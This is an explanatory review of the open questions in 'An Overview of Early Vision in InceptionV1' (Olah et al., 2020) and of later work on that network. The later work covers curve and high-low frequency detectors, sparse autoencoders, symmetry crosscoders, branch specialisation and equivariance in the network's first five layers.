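# Open questions in "An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1" (Olah et al., 2020) and what later work found

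## What does the article catalogue, and what does it leave unexplained?

*An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* is a 2020 article by Chris Olah and five colleagues at the AI company OpenAI, published in Distill, an online machine learning journal. It catalogues 1,056 pattern detectors that one neural network learned. The team sorted them by hand into families of similar detectors.

InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, is an image classifier from Google that predicts what a photograph shows. It won the classification task of the 2014 ImageNet challenge, a contest based on a large collection of labelled photographs, according to *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, a 2019 article on the same network. Its rules for recognising things came from gradient descent, not from a programmer. This training procedure repeatedly adjusts the numbers in the network, called weights, in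 whichever direction reduces its errors.

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network. In a convolutional layer, a small grid of weights slides across the image, or across the output of the previous layer. At each position the layer multiplies the values under the grid by the weights and adds up the products. A step called ReLU then replaces any negative total with zero. For inputs x₁, x₂, … and weights w₁, w₂, … the result is

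max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b),

where b is a constant that the network also learns. A positive weight means that the input excites the detector, and a negative weight means that it inhibits it. One such detector, applied in the same way at every position, is a channel of the layer. The article's word for it is a neuron, or a unit.

The catalogue was an early article in the Circuits project, a Distill series aimed at understanding InceptionV1 neuron by neuron. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) opened the series and defined most of its terms. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as an edge or a floppy ear, using a single neuron or a combination of neurons. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them, viewed as a computation. A family is a set of features in one layer that detect small variations of the same thing, such as the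 same curve at different angles.

InceptionV1 has around 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group of people to consider studying them all. The article starts with the first five layers, which contain about a tenth of the neurons, because they are close to the pixels and their circuits are only a few steps deep.

### How the team sorted the neurons

Olah's team drew on several kinds of evidence about each neuron. One was feature visualisation, in which a program starts from an arbitrary image and adjusts it by gradient descent until the neuron responds as strongly as possible. Whatever ends up in the picture is there because it raised the neuron's activity, so the method gives evidence of cause as well as correlation. However, as Olah and two colleagues had explained in *Feature Visualization* (2017), optimisation generally produces one extreme example, whereas a search through real photographs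 can also show what excites a neuron weakly or moderately. The team therefore also looked at dataset examples, the ImageNet pictures that activate a neuron.

One kind of evidence may not be enough to show what a neuron detects. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a 2020 talk by Olah, gives the example of a neuron in a later layer that fires for photographs of dog heads. The photographs alone don't show whether it detects heads, only snouts, or a fur texture found on heads. The synthesised image for this neuron contained a snout, eyes and fur in roughly the arrangement of a head, which suggests that it detects heads.

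The team's remaining evidence came from the weights, which they used to examine how each neuron draws on the previous layer and how the next layer uses its output. Readers of the article can click on any neuron to see the 50 units it connects to most strongly in each direction, which helps address the concern that the team picked only tidy examples. For many neurons in the last two of the five layers, the weights are approximate. These neurons receive their input through two convolutions in a row, and the team multiplied the two sets of weights into one, ignoring the ReLU in between.

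The amount of evidence behind the catalogue's entries varies. Some neurons were studied with many experiments and became the subject of whole articles, while many others received only a few minutes of inspection.

The authors also compared their labels with those of Network Dissection, an automatic method that names a neuron after the labelled image content its activity best matches. In layer mixed3b, the method often matched neurons to whole objects that such an early layer could hardly recognise. It labelled one unit a cat detector, for example, but the authors thought the unit detected whiskers pointing left.

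"An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1" describes its neuron families as ad hoc. Olah et al. suspected that some were "real", but many were categories of convenience or ones in which they had little confidence, and the main purpose was to help researchers find their way around. Their model was Dmitri Mendeleev, who is said to have arrived at the periodic table by writing the elements on cards and rearranging them, though some historians doubt that he used cards. They concluded that sorting things can be useful before anyone has a theory to justify it, as when biologists classified species long before they had genetics or the theory of evolution.

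### The five layers

The first layer, conv2d0, has 64 neurons, each covering a 7 × 7 grid of pixels. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) count 28 of them (44%) as Gabor filters, which have small striped patterns and respond to edges at one orientation and position. Most of the others are colour-contrast detectors, which respond to one colour on one side and a roughly opposite colour on the other. The two families together make up 85% of the layer, according to *Distill*, a Dynamically Typed newsletter item on the article, which leaves nine or ten neurons outside both.

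The next layer, conv2d1, also has 64 neurons, but its grid is a single point, so each neuron can only mix the first layer's outputs at one location and cannot assemble a larger shape. It can still make detectors less specific. The team found complex Gabor detectors here, which resemble the "complex cells" in the visual cortex and respond to an edge at a given orientation largely regardless of its exact position. Dey and colleagues list the other families as Gabor-like, low-frequency, colour-contrast, multicolour, colour and hatch units, plus a remainder.

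Shape detectors first appear in conv2d2, which has 192 neurons and a 3 × 3 grid. About a quarter of its units are line detectors, which prefer one longer line to a striped patch. There are also tiny curve and corner detectors, colour and texture detectors, and one very small circle detector. The weights show clearly how the circle detector is built. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) shows that it draws on edge detectors placed around a centre. At each position, it is excited by edges at right angles to the line from the centre, like the rim of a circle. Conv2d2 also has a detector for lines spreading outwards from a point, which is excited by edges that run along the line from the centre instead.

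The variety increases sharply in mixed3a, which has 256 neurons. ("Mixed" layers run convolutions of several sizes side by side and stack the results.) Curve detectors become prominent here, as do small circle detectors, some of which respond to eyes. The layer also has triangle detectors, early fur detectors and detectors for black and white. Fifteen of its neurons, about 6%, are high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other.

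The last layer in the catalogue, mixed3b, is the largest, with 480 neurons in more than a dozen families. Some detect object boundaries, spirals, S-shapes or "evolutes", which are curves that face away from the middle. The ten main curve detectors make up only 2% of the layer. Other neurons respond to very small heads or to fur that parts in a particular direction. The article attributes the fur detectors to the many dogs in ImageNet. Mixed3b also has plenty of simple colour detectors of a sort found two layers earlier, and the article describes it as straddling two levels of abstraction.

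### Three circuits, step by step

The complex Gabor detector in conv2d1 responds to edges that a single Gabor filter in the first layer misses. When a Gabor filter lies over an edge of matching orientation and the bright side falls on the positive stripes, the weighted sum is large and positive. If light and dark are swapped, the sum is just as large but negative, and ReLU turns it into zero. Shifting the edge sideways by one stripe can have the same effect, so the filter misses edges at some positions.

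Gabor filters almost always come in pairs, however, in InceptionV1 and in other vision networks: for a filter with weights g there is usually another with weights close to −g. A neuron in the next layer that both members of the pair excite equally will compute, apart from scaling and constants,

max(0, g·x) + max(0, −g·x) = |g·x|,

where x is the patch of image and g·x the weighted sum. The absolute value is the same whichever side is dark. At positions where g·x is itself close to zero the pair is silent, but the complex Gabor neuron also has positive weights to further filters at similar orientations, and these can fill the gap. The team calls the pattern a "union over cases". The network first detects each case separately and then accepts any of them. Olah and colleagues describe the same pattern much deeper in InceptionV1, where separate detectors for dog heads facing left and facing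 right feed a neuron that responds to both.

The black-and-white detector in mixed3a responds to the absence of colour, which no earlier colour detector does. The earlier detectors compare one colour with its near opposite, such as blue with yellow. Nearly all the new detector's large weights are negative and connect to colour features in the layer below, so it works almost entirely by inhibition. Olah et al. describe it as computing NOT(colour 1 OR colour 2 OR …). This is roughly max(0, b − w₁c₁ − w₂c₂ − …), where the c's are the activities of the colour neurons, the w's are the sizes of the negative weights, and b is the neuron's input when no colour is present. Any one colour can silence the neuron if it is strong enough, but a faint tint only weakens the response, so the logical formula is an idealisation. Olah et al. suggest that such detectors are useful because greyscale photographs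 may be correlated with particular ImageNet categories. They also trace how the network combines black-and-white and colour signals to build units that detect a grey centre surrounded by colour, or the reverse.

Boundary detectors in mixed3b resemble edge detectors, but their weights show that they combine several signs that one object ends and another begins. The most important is probably the change from fine to smooth texture that high-low frequency detectors pick up, which is common where a sharp object stands before a blurred background. That sign is unreliable alone. *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, a later article in the series, has examples in which such neurons fire at the text of a watermark, or where the brushed metal of a music player meets its shiny screen. Boundary detectors also use changes of colour. They mostly respond whichever side the fine texture or a given colour is on,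 provided that something changes across the line. The authors use this circuit to argue that, in early vision generally, gradient descent creates a feature only if later layers have a use for it. Boundary detection looks like the use that produced the high-low frequency detectors.

### What did not fit

The oddest cases are in the first and simplest layer. In most vision networks, the first-layer filters are clean stripes and colour contrasts, but Olah et al. called those of InceptionV1 "messy". They guessed that the training signal had reached the early layers poorly. Gradient descent works out how to change each weight by passing information about errors backwards from the output, and this signal can degrade in a deep network. InceptionV1 predates two techniques that make deep networks easier to train: batch normalisation, which keeps each layer's activity within a steady range during training,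 and Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight.

The software library TF-Slim includes a version of InceptionV1 with batch normalisation, and its first-layer filters are visibly cleaner than the original's. Olah and colleagues think batch normalisation is the likely reason, but wrote that they had no way of knowing. The comparison supports their explanation without proving it, because the two trained networks may differ in other ways. A more direct test would be to train the same network with and without batch normalisation, keeping everything else the same.

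The team left some neurons out of its named families. In the 2020 talk, Olah estimated that the team had covered about 80% of early vision, compared with roughly 3,000 well-understood neurons out of 10,000 in the whole network. If he meant 80% of the neurons, about 200 in the five layers lacked a good explanation. When Dey and colleagues used the catalogue to predict which image properties an automatic method should discover in the first two layers, they could make no predictions for the unsorted neurons.

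Part of the difficulty is that a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe a unit in a later layer that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, with no shared property that they could find. They call such neurons polysemantic and explain them by superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several of them. In one circuit they found a clean car detector whose signal was spread, in the next layer, across neurons that mainly detect dogs. Later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two seldom appear together. Polysemantic neurons make the weights much harder to interpret, since a connection between two neurons with five meanings each may stand for 25 different relationships. They were an obstacle in early vision as well. Gorton (2024) studied the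 same five layers with sparse autoencoders, models trained to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions that each stand for one feature. Some units that make no sense alone turned out to help represent interpretable features.

The article describes another frustration in mixed3b, where many units are too complicated to describe in terms of lines and colours but not yet specific enough to name after an object. Some seem to be partway to detecting a particular animal body part but still respond to many other things. Such a unit may be polysemantic, or it may be an intermediate step in a computation that people have no word for.

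"Triangle detector" is a good description of some neurons in mixed3a, though it may mislead. The network builds these neurons from line detectors in the previous layer, and triangles do excite them. But later layers often seem to use them simply to detect several edges at once, or as one of many inputs that help detect convex boundaries. The article considers both what excites a neuron and how the network uses it, and here the two kinds of evidence suggest different names.

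### The questions at the end

The authors closed with two sets of questions. One set concerns single features, with curve detectors as the example, and they promised detailed studies of a few such cases:

1. Do the neurons labelled as curve detectors really detect curves?
2. Which kinds of curve make them fire, and how do they behave in borderline cases?
3. How does the network build them from earlier features?

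The other set concerns the families, and the authors left it to future work:

4. Do the families correspond to fundamental clusters of features, or are they a somewhat arbitrary scheme that people happen to find helpful?
5. Is there a better taxonomy, or some other way to understand the whole range of features?
6. Why do features so often form families in the first place?
7. How far do the same families appear in other networks, and is there in some sense a "periodic table" of low-level visual features?
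8. How far can the features of later layers be classified in a similar way?

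## Are the families real, and is there a better way to classify features?

Sorting neurons into families makes sense only if the neurons are labelled correctly. The Circuits team tested the ten main curve detectors in mixed3b and the fifteen high-low frequency detectors in mixed3a far more thoroughly than most families. These two families make up about 2% of the catalogue.

### Do the labels fit the neurons?

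The team first checked the curve detectors against photographs. Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote the catalogue, sorted more than 800 images by hand into four groups: curves at about the expected orientation, imperfect curves, curves more than 45° off, and images without a curve. While sorting, he couldn't see how strongly one curve detector, unit 379, had responded to each image. Images that strongly activated unit 379 reliably showed a curve.

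Strong responses are rare, though. The neuron fires in only about 11% of cases, usually weakly, and many of the weak responses were to images that Cammarata had not labelled as curves. Weighted by strength, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's activity. The team attributed the rest to noisy images and labelling errors. When they traced which earlier neurons had driven the response, they found faint curves in many of the supposedly unrelated images. Their explanation is plausible, but the 55% figure is much less decisive than the strongest responses alone.

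Drawing artificial curves gave the team more control, since they could vary the orientation and radius. The best of these curves produced responses up to 24 standard deviations above the curve detectors' average response to photographs. Each neuron responded to a limited range of orientations but a wide range of radii, and colour and brightness made little difference. Straight edges at the right angle produced a partial response, which is reasonable if a straight edge counts as a curve of infinite radius. One weakness was that barely visible changes to a curve could shift the response by several standard deviations.

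To test the family as a whole, the team took photographs that excited one detector and rotated them. As that detector's response faded, the detector for the next orientation responded more strongly. But the ten neurons left two large gaps and some smaller ones in the circle of orientations. "Double curve" neurons, which respond to curves at two very different orientations, helped fill these gaps.

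The most demanding test was to build the detectors by hand. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh et al., 2021) describes a network of around 50,000 parameters whose weights were set by a small program instead of by training. Its Gabor filters feed simple line detectors, which feed better line detectors and early curve detectors, and these feed full curve detectors. Across a range of radii and orientations, the hand-built neurons respond to drawn curves much as the trained ones do, although they handle colours and textures less well. A working replica is strong evidence that the team had understood the main algorithm, but it can't show that the trained neurons do nothing else. Olah and colleagues accept that the tests don't rule out a rare second stimulus that the neurons also respond to.

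High-low frequency detectors are a harder case for human labelling because nobody had expected to find them. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* tested the neurons on synthetic images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse pattern on the other, varying the orientation and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each neuron responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the family covered all 360 degrees.

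The researchers had another reason to group these neurons, based on their weights. They factorised the weights, which means approximating them with a few shared patterns, and found that the detectors draw on the same two sets of earlier neurons. One set responds to fine texture and the other to coarse texture, largely regardless of orientation. A detector is excited by fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other, and inhibited by the reverse. Only the spatial arrangement differs between detectors, so the members of this family are built alike as well as looking alike. InceptionV1 passes the signal through a narrow set of channels just before this layer, which may make the two sets stand out more sharply, but the researchers found similar pairs in networks without that bottleneck.

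Most labels in the catalogue rest on much less evidence, and automatic labelling does not solve the problem. Network Dissection picks the closest match from a fixed list of labels, even when the match is poor. It labelled unit 372 in mixed3b, an apparent whisker detector, as a cat detector. People can invent a better label, but after a few minutes of looking it is still a guess. In mixed4a, the first layer after those in the catalogue, one neuron looked like an upward-facing curve detector with some confusing extra responses. Photographs showed that it detected the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle.

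### When neurons are the wrong things to sort

A neuron with several unrelated functions has no single correct label, however carefully researchers test it. If the superposition hypothesis is correct, neurons are the wrong units to classify.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the features themselves. It takes the activity of a layer at one position in an image, a list of numbers x, and rewrites it as

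x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Each d is a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of activity across the layer's neurons. Each f is zero or a positive number that measures how strongly the pattern is present, and b is a constant. There are usually several times as many directions as neurons. Training adjusts everything to minimise, roughly,

(reconstruction error)² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The second term is a sparsity penalty. It pushes most of the f's to zero on any given image, so the SAE has to reconstruct the activations from a few directions. A larger λ strengthens the penalty. Researchers don't specify the features in advance. They interpret the directions after training, using the same feature visualisations and dataset examples as for neurons.

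In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained SAEs on the catalogue's five layers, with two to eight times as many features as neurons. In mixed3b, some SAE features closely matched the known curve detectors. Others responded to drawn curves at orientations where the family had no neuron, filling several gaps. This is a fairly mild correction to the catalogue, since it keeps the curve family and adds members to it.

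Other results give more reason to doubt the original labels. "An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1" could not classify neuron 44 in conv2d1. Gorton's SAE split it into features for brightness gradients at various orientations, colour contrast and complex Gabor patterns, which belong in different families. The SAE also split neurons that already had a sensible description. Unit 376 in mixed3b responds to boundaries, especially with fur on one side, and the SAE separated it into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one at the same orientation.

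The double curve neuron mixed3b/359 was an obvious candidate for superposition. The SAE split it mainly into three features: a curve at one orientation, a curve at the other, and a remaining double curve. Gorton suspected that the remaining double curve was a failure of the SAE and trained two more with higher sparsity penalties. As the penalty rose, the double curve's maximum activation fell and those of the two single curves rose. This fits the idea that the neuron combines two separate features. However, it also means that which features the SAE finds depends on a setting the researcher chooses, and the experiment gives no independent way to decide which setting is right.

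Gorton presents all of these as examples and believes they are typical. They may well be, but Gorton does not count how many neurons split cleanly or how many SAE features make sense, so the paper doesn't show how much of the 2020 catalogue would change.

### Grouping features by symmetry

Even with better items to classify, researchers still have to decide how to group them. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, tried to automate this. A crosscoder is a variant of the SAE, first used to find matching features in different layers or models. Gorton's version finds matching features across transformed copies of the same image.

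Gorton ran 32 versions of each ImageNet picture through InceptionV1: 16 rotations, in steps of 22.5°, and their mirror images. The crosscoder receives the mixed3b activity for the original picture only and predicts the activity for all 32 versions. Each feature it learns is therefore a list of 32 blocks, one for each version. Rotating or reflecting a feature only rearranges its blocks.

This gives a measure of similarity that ignores orientation. Ordinary cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. Gorton compared features i and j using

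Sᵢⱼ = max cos(fᵢ, g(fⱼ)),

where the maximum is over all 32 transformations g. A curve opening upwards and a curve opening to the left may look quite different to begin with. After a quarter turn they line up, and S is close to 1.

Gorton then plotted the features with UMAP, which places similar items close together on a map. The features formed distinct clusters that largely matched the families the Circuits team had proposed for the layer. Features from an ordinary SAE showed some structure within families such as the curves, but the borders between families were much less clear. The blocks also show each feature's symmetry, such as whether it matches itself after half a turn, as a line detector does, or only after a full turn, as a curve detector does.

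This is probably the best evidence that the hand-made families reflect something in the network, but it is limited because Gorton chose rotations and reflections in advance. A method that treats rotated copies as identical will group them together, and it has no similar way to group features that differ in colour or size. Gorton suggests using changes of scale or hue in future work, which might produce different families.

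The crosscoder was trained differently from the ordinary SAE, but its map also used the measure that ignores orientation, while the SAE's map used plain cosine similarity. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the measure alone. Gorton describes earlier work on applying the same kind of measure to ordinary SAE features in an appendix, but gives no results.

Finally, the study covers a single layer, and Gorton judged the match with the 2020 families by eye. A stricter test would count how often the same features appear together in both the clusters and the catalogue, and check whether a different mapping method produces the same clusters. Even on Gorton's map, some categories are not sharply defined. The "divots and corners" cluster ranges continuously from angular to curved, so anyone separating the two would have to choose where to divide them.

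### Branches and continuous scales

InceptionV1's architecture provides a way to group features without starting from human labels. Each mixed layer has side-by-side convolutions that form separate branches, and training determines which features form on which branch. Voss, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Branch Specialization*, found that all 30 curve-related neurons in mixed3b were on the branch with 5 × 5 filters, which has 96 of the layer's 480 neurons. They estimated the probability of this happening by chance at less than 1 in 10²⁰. In mixed3a, all nine detectors that compare black and white with colour were on the 5 × 5 branch, which has 32 of 256 neurons.

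Filter size is a possible confounder, since large filters may suit curves. Voss and colleagues point out that the 5 × 5 branch of mixed3a has no curve detectors, although the layer contains similar features at the same scale. They guess that a feedback loop develops in training, in which the early part of a branch forms features that the later part can use, and the later part comes to rely on them.

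They also found signs of such a grouping in layers without branches. In a version of InceptionV1, they analysed which first-layer neurons connect strongly to the same second-layer neurons. The main division was between colour and black and white, and the next seemed to be frequency. A taxonomy could therefore group features by what they connect to, without anyone having to judge how they look.

However, the branches support broader groups than the catalogue's families. The 30 "curve-related" neurons include plain curves, circles, spirals and S-shapes, and the same branch has a disproportionate number of boundary, eye and fur detectors. SAE features also divide less cleanly between branches than neurons do. When Gorton trained an SAE on all the branches of mixed3b together, even the most specialised feature had only about 80% of its positive weight on the 5 × 5 branch. Curve features were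 among the most concentrated, some other features were almost absent from that branch, and many were spread across several branches. Gorton's main experiments would have missed features that cross between branches, because they used one branch at a time in mixed3a and mixed3b. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, found similar partial specialisation in the next five layers, again through selected examples.

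Another option is to replace categories with a few continuous scales that describe a layer. In neuroscience, a tuning dimension is a property that accounts for much of the variation in a group of neurons' responses. To find such dimensions automatically, Dey and colleagues recorded a layer's activity at one random position in each of a million images, then used independent component analysis (ICA), which separates mixed signals into independent sources. For each of the 16 resulting components, they synthesised a series of images running from one end of the scale to the other and looked at what changed.

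The first test of ICA used 28 artificial Gabor filters that varied in frequency (how fine the stripes are), angle and phase (roughly, which side of an edge is dark). ICA recovered all three properties, while each of three competing methods missed at least one. On the first two layers of InceptionV1, ICA recovered the same three properties, plus four colour contrasts such as orange against blue. A Gabor filter can then be described by its values on these properties instead of by its membership in a family.

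The work by Dey and colleagues doesn't independently support the catalogue, because they used the catalogue to decide which properties to expect. They warn that people are more likely to notice a change they are looking for. Their score also measures only whether the expected properties turned up, not whether every component had a clear meaning. They stopped after two layers, partly because later layers have more neurons and no obvious list of properties to check against.

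### How far can SAE features be trusted?

Continuous properties are awkward for SAEs as well, since an SAE describes activity with separate directions. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small SAEs on points around a circle. SAEs with more features did slightly better by giving each feature a shorter arc of the circle, and adding features kept helping until there were dozens. An SAE might do the same with curve orientation. If so, the number of curve features it finds would depend partly on its size, and the new detectors that filled the gaps in 2024 would not show how many distinct curve features InceptionV1 has.

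Tiling may also crowd out other features. Michaud and colleagues modelled an SAE that divides a fixed number of features among everything in the data. They assumed that the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^−(1+α), and that the error on a continuous feature falls as n^−β when the SAE devotes n features to it. If β is smaller than α, the error on common continuous features falls so slowly that a large SAE does best by devoting more and more of its features to them. In one simulation with a single continuous feature, an SAE with 100 million features learned only 3 million of the features in the data.

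We still don't know whether this happens in real networks, because nobody knows the true values of α and β. The tiling stopped early when the points in the toy data varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle. Curves in photographs vary in clarity as well as orientation, so InceptionV1 may be closer to this more reassuring case.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks and its use for AI safety, lists further known problems with SAEs. Some features never fire, some duplicate each other, and some split into narrower features or absorb part of another feature's role. Training the same SAE again from a different random start can also produce different features. This last problem matters most for a taxonomy, because a list of features is of limited use if repeating the analysis changes it.

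One proposed remedy is to use a small block of directions as the unit instead of a single direction, because a block can represent a curved surface as well as a line. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial data made by adding together known shapes, such as circles and spheres. Their block methods recovered 93–97% of the variation in each shape, compared with about 53% for an ordinary SAE, which broke the shapes into fragments. They had built the data to fit the assumption behind the blocks, so the gap may be smaller in a real network. In InceptionV1, they report that the curve detectors all read from one continuous curve manifold. If so, the ten neurons and Gorton's additional features are samples from that manifold.

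## Why do features form families?

Researchers have offered two main explanations. One is symmetry. Because an edge or a curve can appear at any angle, the network learns the same detector in many orientations. The other is that the features in a family detect different values of one continuous property, such as the orientation of a curve. Both explanations describe InceptionV1 fairly well, but neither fully explains why training produces these families.

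### Families as transformed copies

In their article on naturally occurring equivariance, Olah and colleagues treat a family as a set of transformed copies of one detector. A function f is equivariant if

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

for every transformation g in some set. Transforming the input and then applying f gives the same result as applying f first and then making a matching change to the output. Convolution has this property for shifts by design. If the picture moves to the right, the pattern of activity in the layer moves to the right as well, ignoring steps that shrink the image.

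For the ten curve detectors in mixed3b, x is a patch of image and f(x) is a list of ten activities. Suppose the detectors were exactly 36° apart and a certain curve produced

(0.2, 1, 0.2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0).

Turning the patch by 36° about its centre would then produce

(0, 0.2, 1, 0.2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0).

In the equation, g rotates the picture on the left side and moves every number one place along the list on the right side, with the last number returning to the front. A rotation of 18° has no exact counterpart, because there is no neuron halfway between two others. The real detectors are also unevenly spaced, so the equation holds only approximately. Olah and colleagues accept this and still count groups with missing members as families.

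They found several kinds of equivariance in InceptionV1:

| Transformation | Example | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Curve, line and high-low frequency detectors | Very common in early vision |
| Scale | Circle detectors of many sizes | Usually across layers, with larger circles in later ones |
| Hue | Detectors for one hue in the centre and the opposing hue around it | Up to the seventh or eighth layer |
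| Hue and rotation together | Colour-contrast detectors | Very common in early vision |
| Reflection | Dog snouts facing left and right, S-curves | Middle layers |

Hue and rotation interact in the colour-contrast detectors. For example, swapping the hues in a detector for green on the left and purple on the right has the same effect as rotating it by 180°, so the family has half as many distinct members as there are combinations of hue and rotation.

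In the middle layers, rotated copies become less prominent and left-right pairs become common, probably because an edge can lie at any angle, while a dog in a photograph is usually upright but may face either way. Olah and colleagues also include looser cases, such as dog heads with short and long snouts, though they concede these may not be equivariance in the classical sense.

### The weights rotate too

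The symmetry also appears in the connections between neurons. For example, a neuron that responds to a green centre surrounded by purple takes input from green-purple contrast detectors at various angles. To the right of the centre, the detector for green on the left and purple on the right has positive weights. Above the centre, the detector for green below purple, which is a quarter-turn further round, has positive weights. Each detector has negative weights on the opposite side of the centre.

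The weights from each input detector rotate with that detector's orientation. Although every input depends on orientation, the neuron that combines them responds in much the same way however the image is rotated. High-low frequency detectors do the reverse, combining inputs that are largely insensitive to orientation into outputs that depend on it.

When both layers contain families, the rule is

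W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b)),

where W is the weight between two neurons and T replaces each neuron with its transformed copy. The weight therefore depends only on how the two neurons are related. For example, a curve detector excites the detector for the same orientation in the next layer and inhibits the one for the opposite orientation, whichever orientation it starts from. Designers of equivariant networks impose this rule. InceptionV1 follows it approximately without anyone having imposed it.

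This helps explain how a family in one layer leads to families in the next, but not why gradient descent arrives at symmetric weights to begin with.

### Testing the symmetry explanation

Olah and colleagues tested their account by building the symmetry in. They trained a network loosely based on InceptionV1 on ImageNet. Half of its neurons had to come in sets of 16 rotated copies, and the other half had to respond identically however the image was turned. The team made no effort to tune the network, and its accuracy was "abysmal". Even so, its version of mixed3b contained recognisable analogues of the curve, boundary, divot and oriented fur detectors. (Divot detectors respond to sharp curves that stick out.)

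The design fixed the number of copies but left the patterns to training, which could have filled the rotating half of the network with unfamiliar ones. The return of these four families is therefore reasonable evidence that the templates are useful and weren't invented by the people who sorted the neurons. The experiment can't show why an ordinary network learns rotated copies, because the designers built them into this one. It also used a single network that performed poorly, and the team matched the families by eye.

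Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, replaced inspection by eye with a numerical score. They recorded a channel's response to a rotated image, then rotated each channel's response to the original image by the same amount and looked for the closest match. A high score can mean that the layer contains rotated copies of a feature, or that a single channel responds equally to a feature at any rotation, so they scored invariance separately. They could test only quarter-turns, because other angles don't map a grid of pixels exactly onto itself.

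In one experiment, they trained a small seven-layer network on handwritten digits in three ways. In the first, the digits were upright. In the second, each digit had a random quarter-turn that the network had to ignore. In the third, the network had to identify the turn as well as the digit. The early and middle layers had about the same rotation equivariance in all three cases, and much more equivariance than invariance. The network had therefore learned rotated copies in separate channels, as InceptionV1 does, whether or not its training images were rotated.

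This is some evidence against the idea that networks learn rotated copies of features because they see rotated objects. They could still learn them from seeing edges in many directions, since even upright digits contain such strokes. A more direct test would be to train a network on images whose edges run in only a few directions and see whether the other orientations disappear from its families.

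Bruintjes and colleagues also looked for conditions that increase learned equivariance:

- **Data augmentation**, which means altering the training images at random. Random crops and a mixture of alterations called RandAugment increased equivariance to shifts in the middle and late layers of a network trained on small photographs. Horizontal flips had no clear effect.
- **Smaller capacity.** Networks with fewer channels per layer were more equivariant to shifts. The researchers suggest that a small network has to represent images more compactly.
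- **Convolution.** Four convolutional networks had more equivariance to shifts and rotations in their intermediate layers than a Vision Transformer and an MLP-Mixer, two designs that process an image as a set of patches.

However, the results on augmentation and capacity provide little evidence about families. For shifts, the equivariance and invariance scores were the same, which means individual channels responded consistently to shifted images and the networks had not learned a separate channel for each shift. A family of rotated copies uses up channels, so a shortage of channels might have the opposite effect on families.

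The comparison of architectures does cover rotation, and the early layers of all six networks had rotation equivariance that was not just invariance. But the researchers used pretrained networks that differed in many ways, so they can't attribute the difference to convolution alone. Rotation equivariance before the final stages also had little correlation with ImageNet accuracy. This is weak evidence from only six networks, but it doesn't suggest that more rotational symmetry makes a better classifier.

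### Families as samples from a manifold

The other explanation starts from the activity of the whole layer. Where an ordinary SAE has one direction per feature, the block-sparse featurizers of Fel and colleagues have several:

x ≈ z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + …

Here x is the layer's activity, each D is a block of b directions, and each z is a list of b numbers, which may be negative. The version used on InceptionV1 keeps the few blocks with the longest z and sets the rest to zero. The length of z measures how strongly a feature is present, and the position within the block shows which version of the feature it is. One block can therefore represent both a curve and its angle.

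Fel and colleagues gave each block 16 dimensions, many more than a circle needs, and varied the orientation of drawn curves through 360°. A single block stayed active throughout, whereas each curve neuron or SAE feature covers only a narrow range of orientations. As the curve turned, the block's contribution to the layer's activity traced a closed loop.

They described the loop as a sum of harmonics. If θ is the orientation of the curve, harmonic ω is a combination of cos(ωθ) and sin(ωθ), so it goes round its own loop ω times while the curve turns once. The first three harmonics accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variation in the block's contribution.

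A curve at 40° sits at 40° on the first loop, 80° on the second and 120° on the third. Rotating the curve by 180° moves it to 220° on the first loop, 80° on the second (440° − 360°) and 300° on the third (660° − 360°). The two curves therefore share a position on the second loop but are on opposite sides of the first and third. The higher harmonics, which are the second and third loops, are useful for finer distinctions. Curves at 40° and 50° are 10° apart on the first loop but 20° and 30° apart on the others.

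Any repeating response can be written as a sum of enough harmonics, so finding some is not surprising in itself. In an appendix, Fel and colleagues built a null baseline by keeping the first harmonic of the block's input, replacing everything else with random noise of equal energy, and running this through the same block. The second and third harmonics then each carried about 0.04% of the variation, several hundred times less than in the real network.

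The baseline rules out noise, but ten separate detectors with bell-shaped responses to orientation would also produce higher harmonics, because a narrow bell is not a single sine wave. If the bells were evenly spaced and had a standard deviation of 25°, the first three harmonics would account for about 54%, 30% and 12% of the variation. A 16-dimensional block also has room for ten separate directions. The harmonics, though real, therefore don't show that the network uses a continuous code instead of ten overlapping detectors. A baseline made of such detectors would be a harder test.

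Fel and colleagues also use the second harmonic to explain why some families of curve detectors would repeat every 180°, an observation they attribute to the 2020 equivariance article. They seem to have misread the article, in which the families that repeat every 180° appear to be edge and line detectors.

A weaker effect in earlier curve detectors might fit. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) describes "echoes" in conv2d2 and mixed3a, where a neuron responds strongly to one range of orientations and weakly to the opposite range. An echo would add to the second harmonic. But the detectors in mixed3b, the best-known members of the family, have no echoes.

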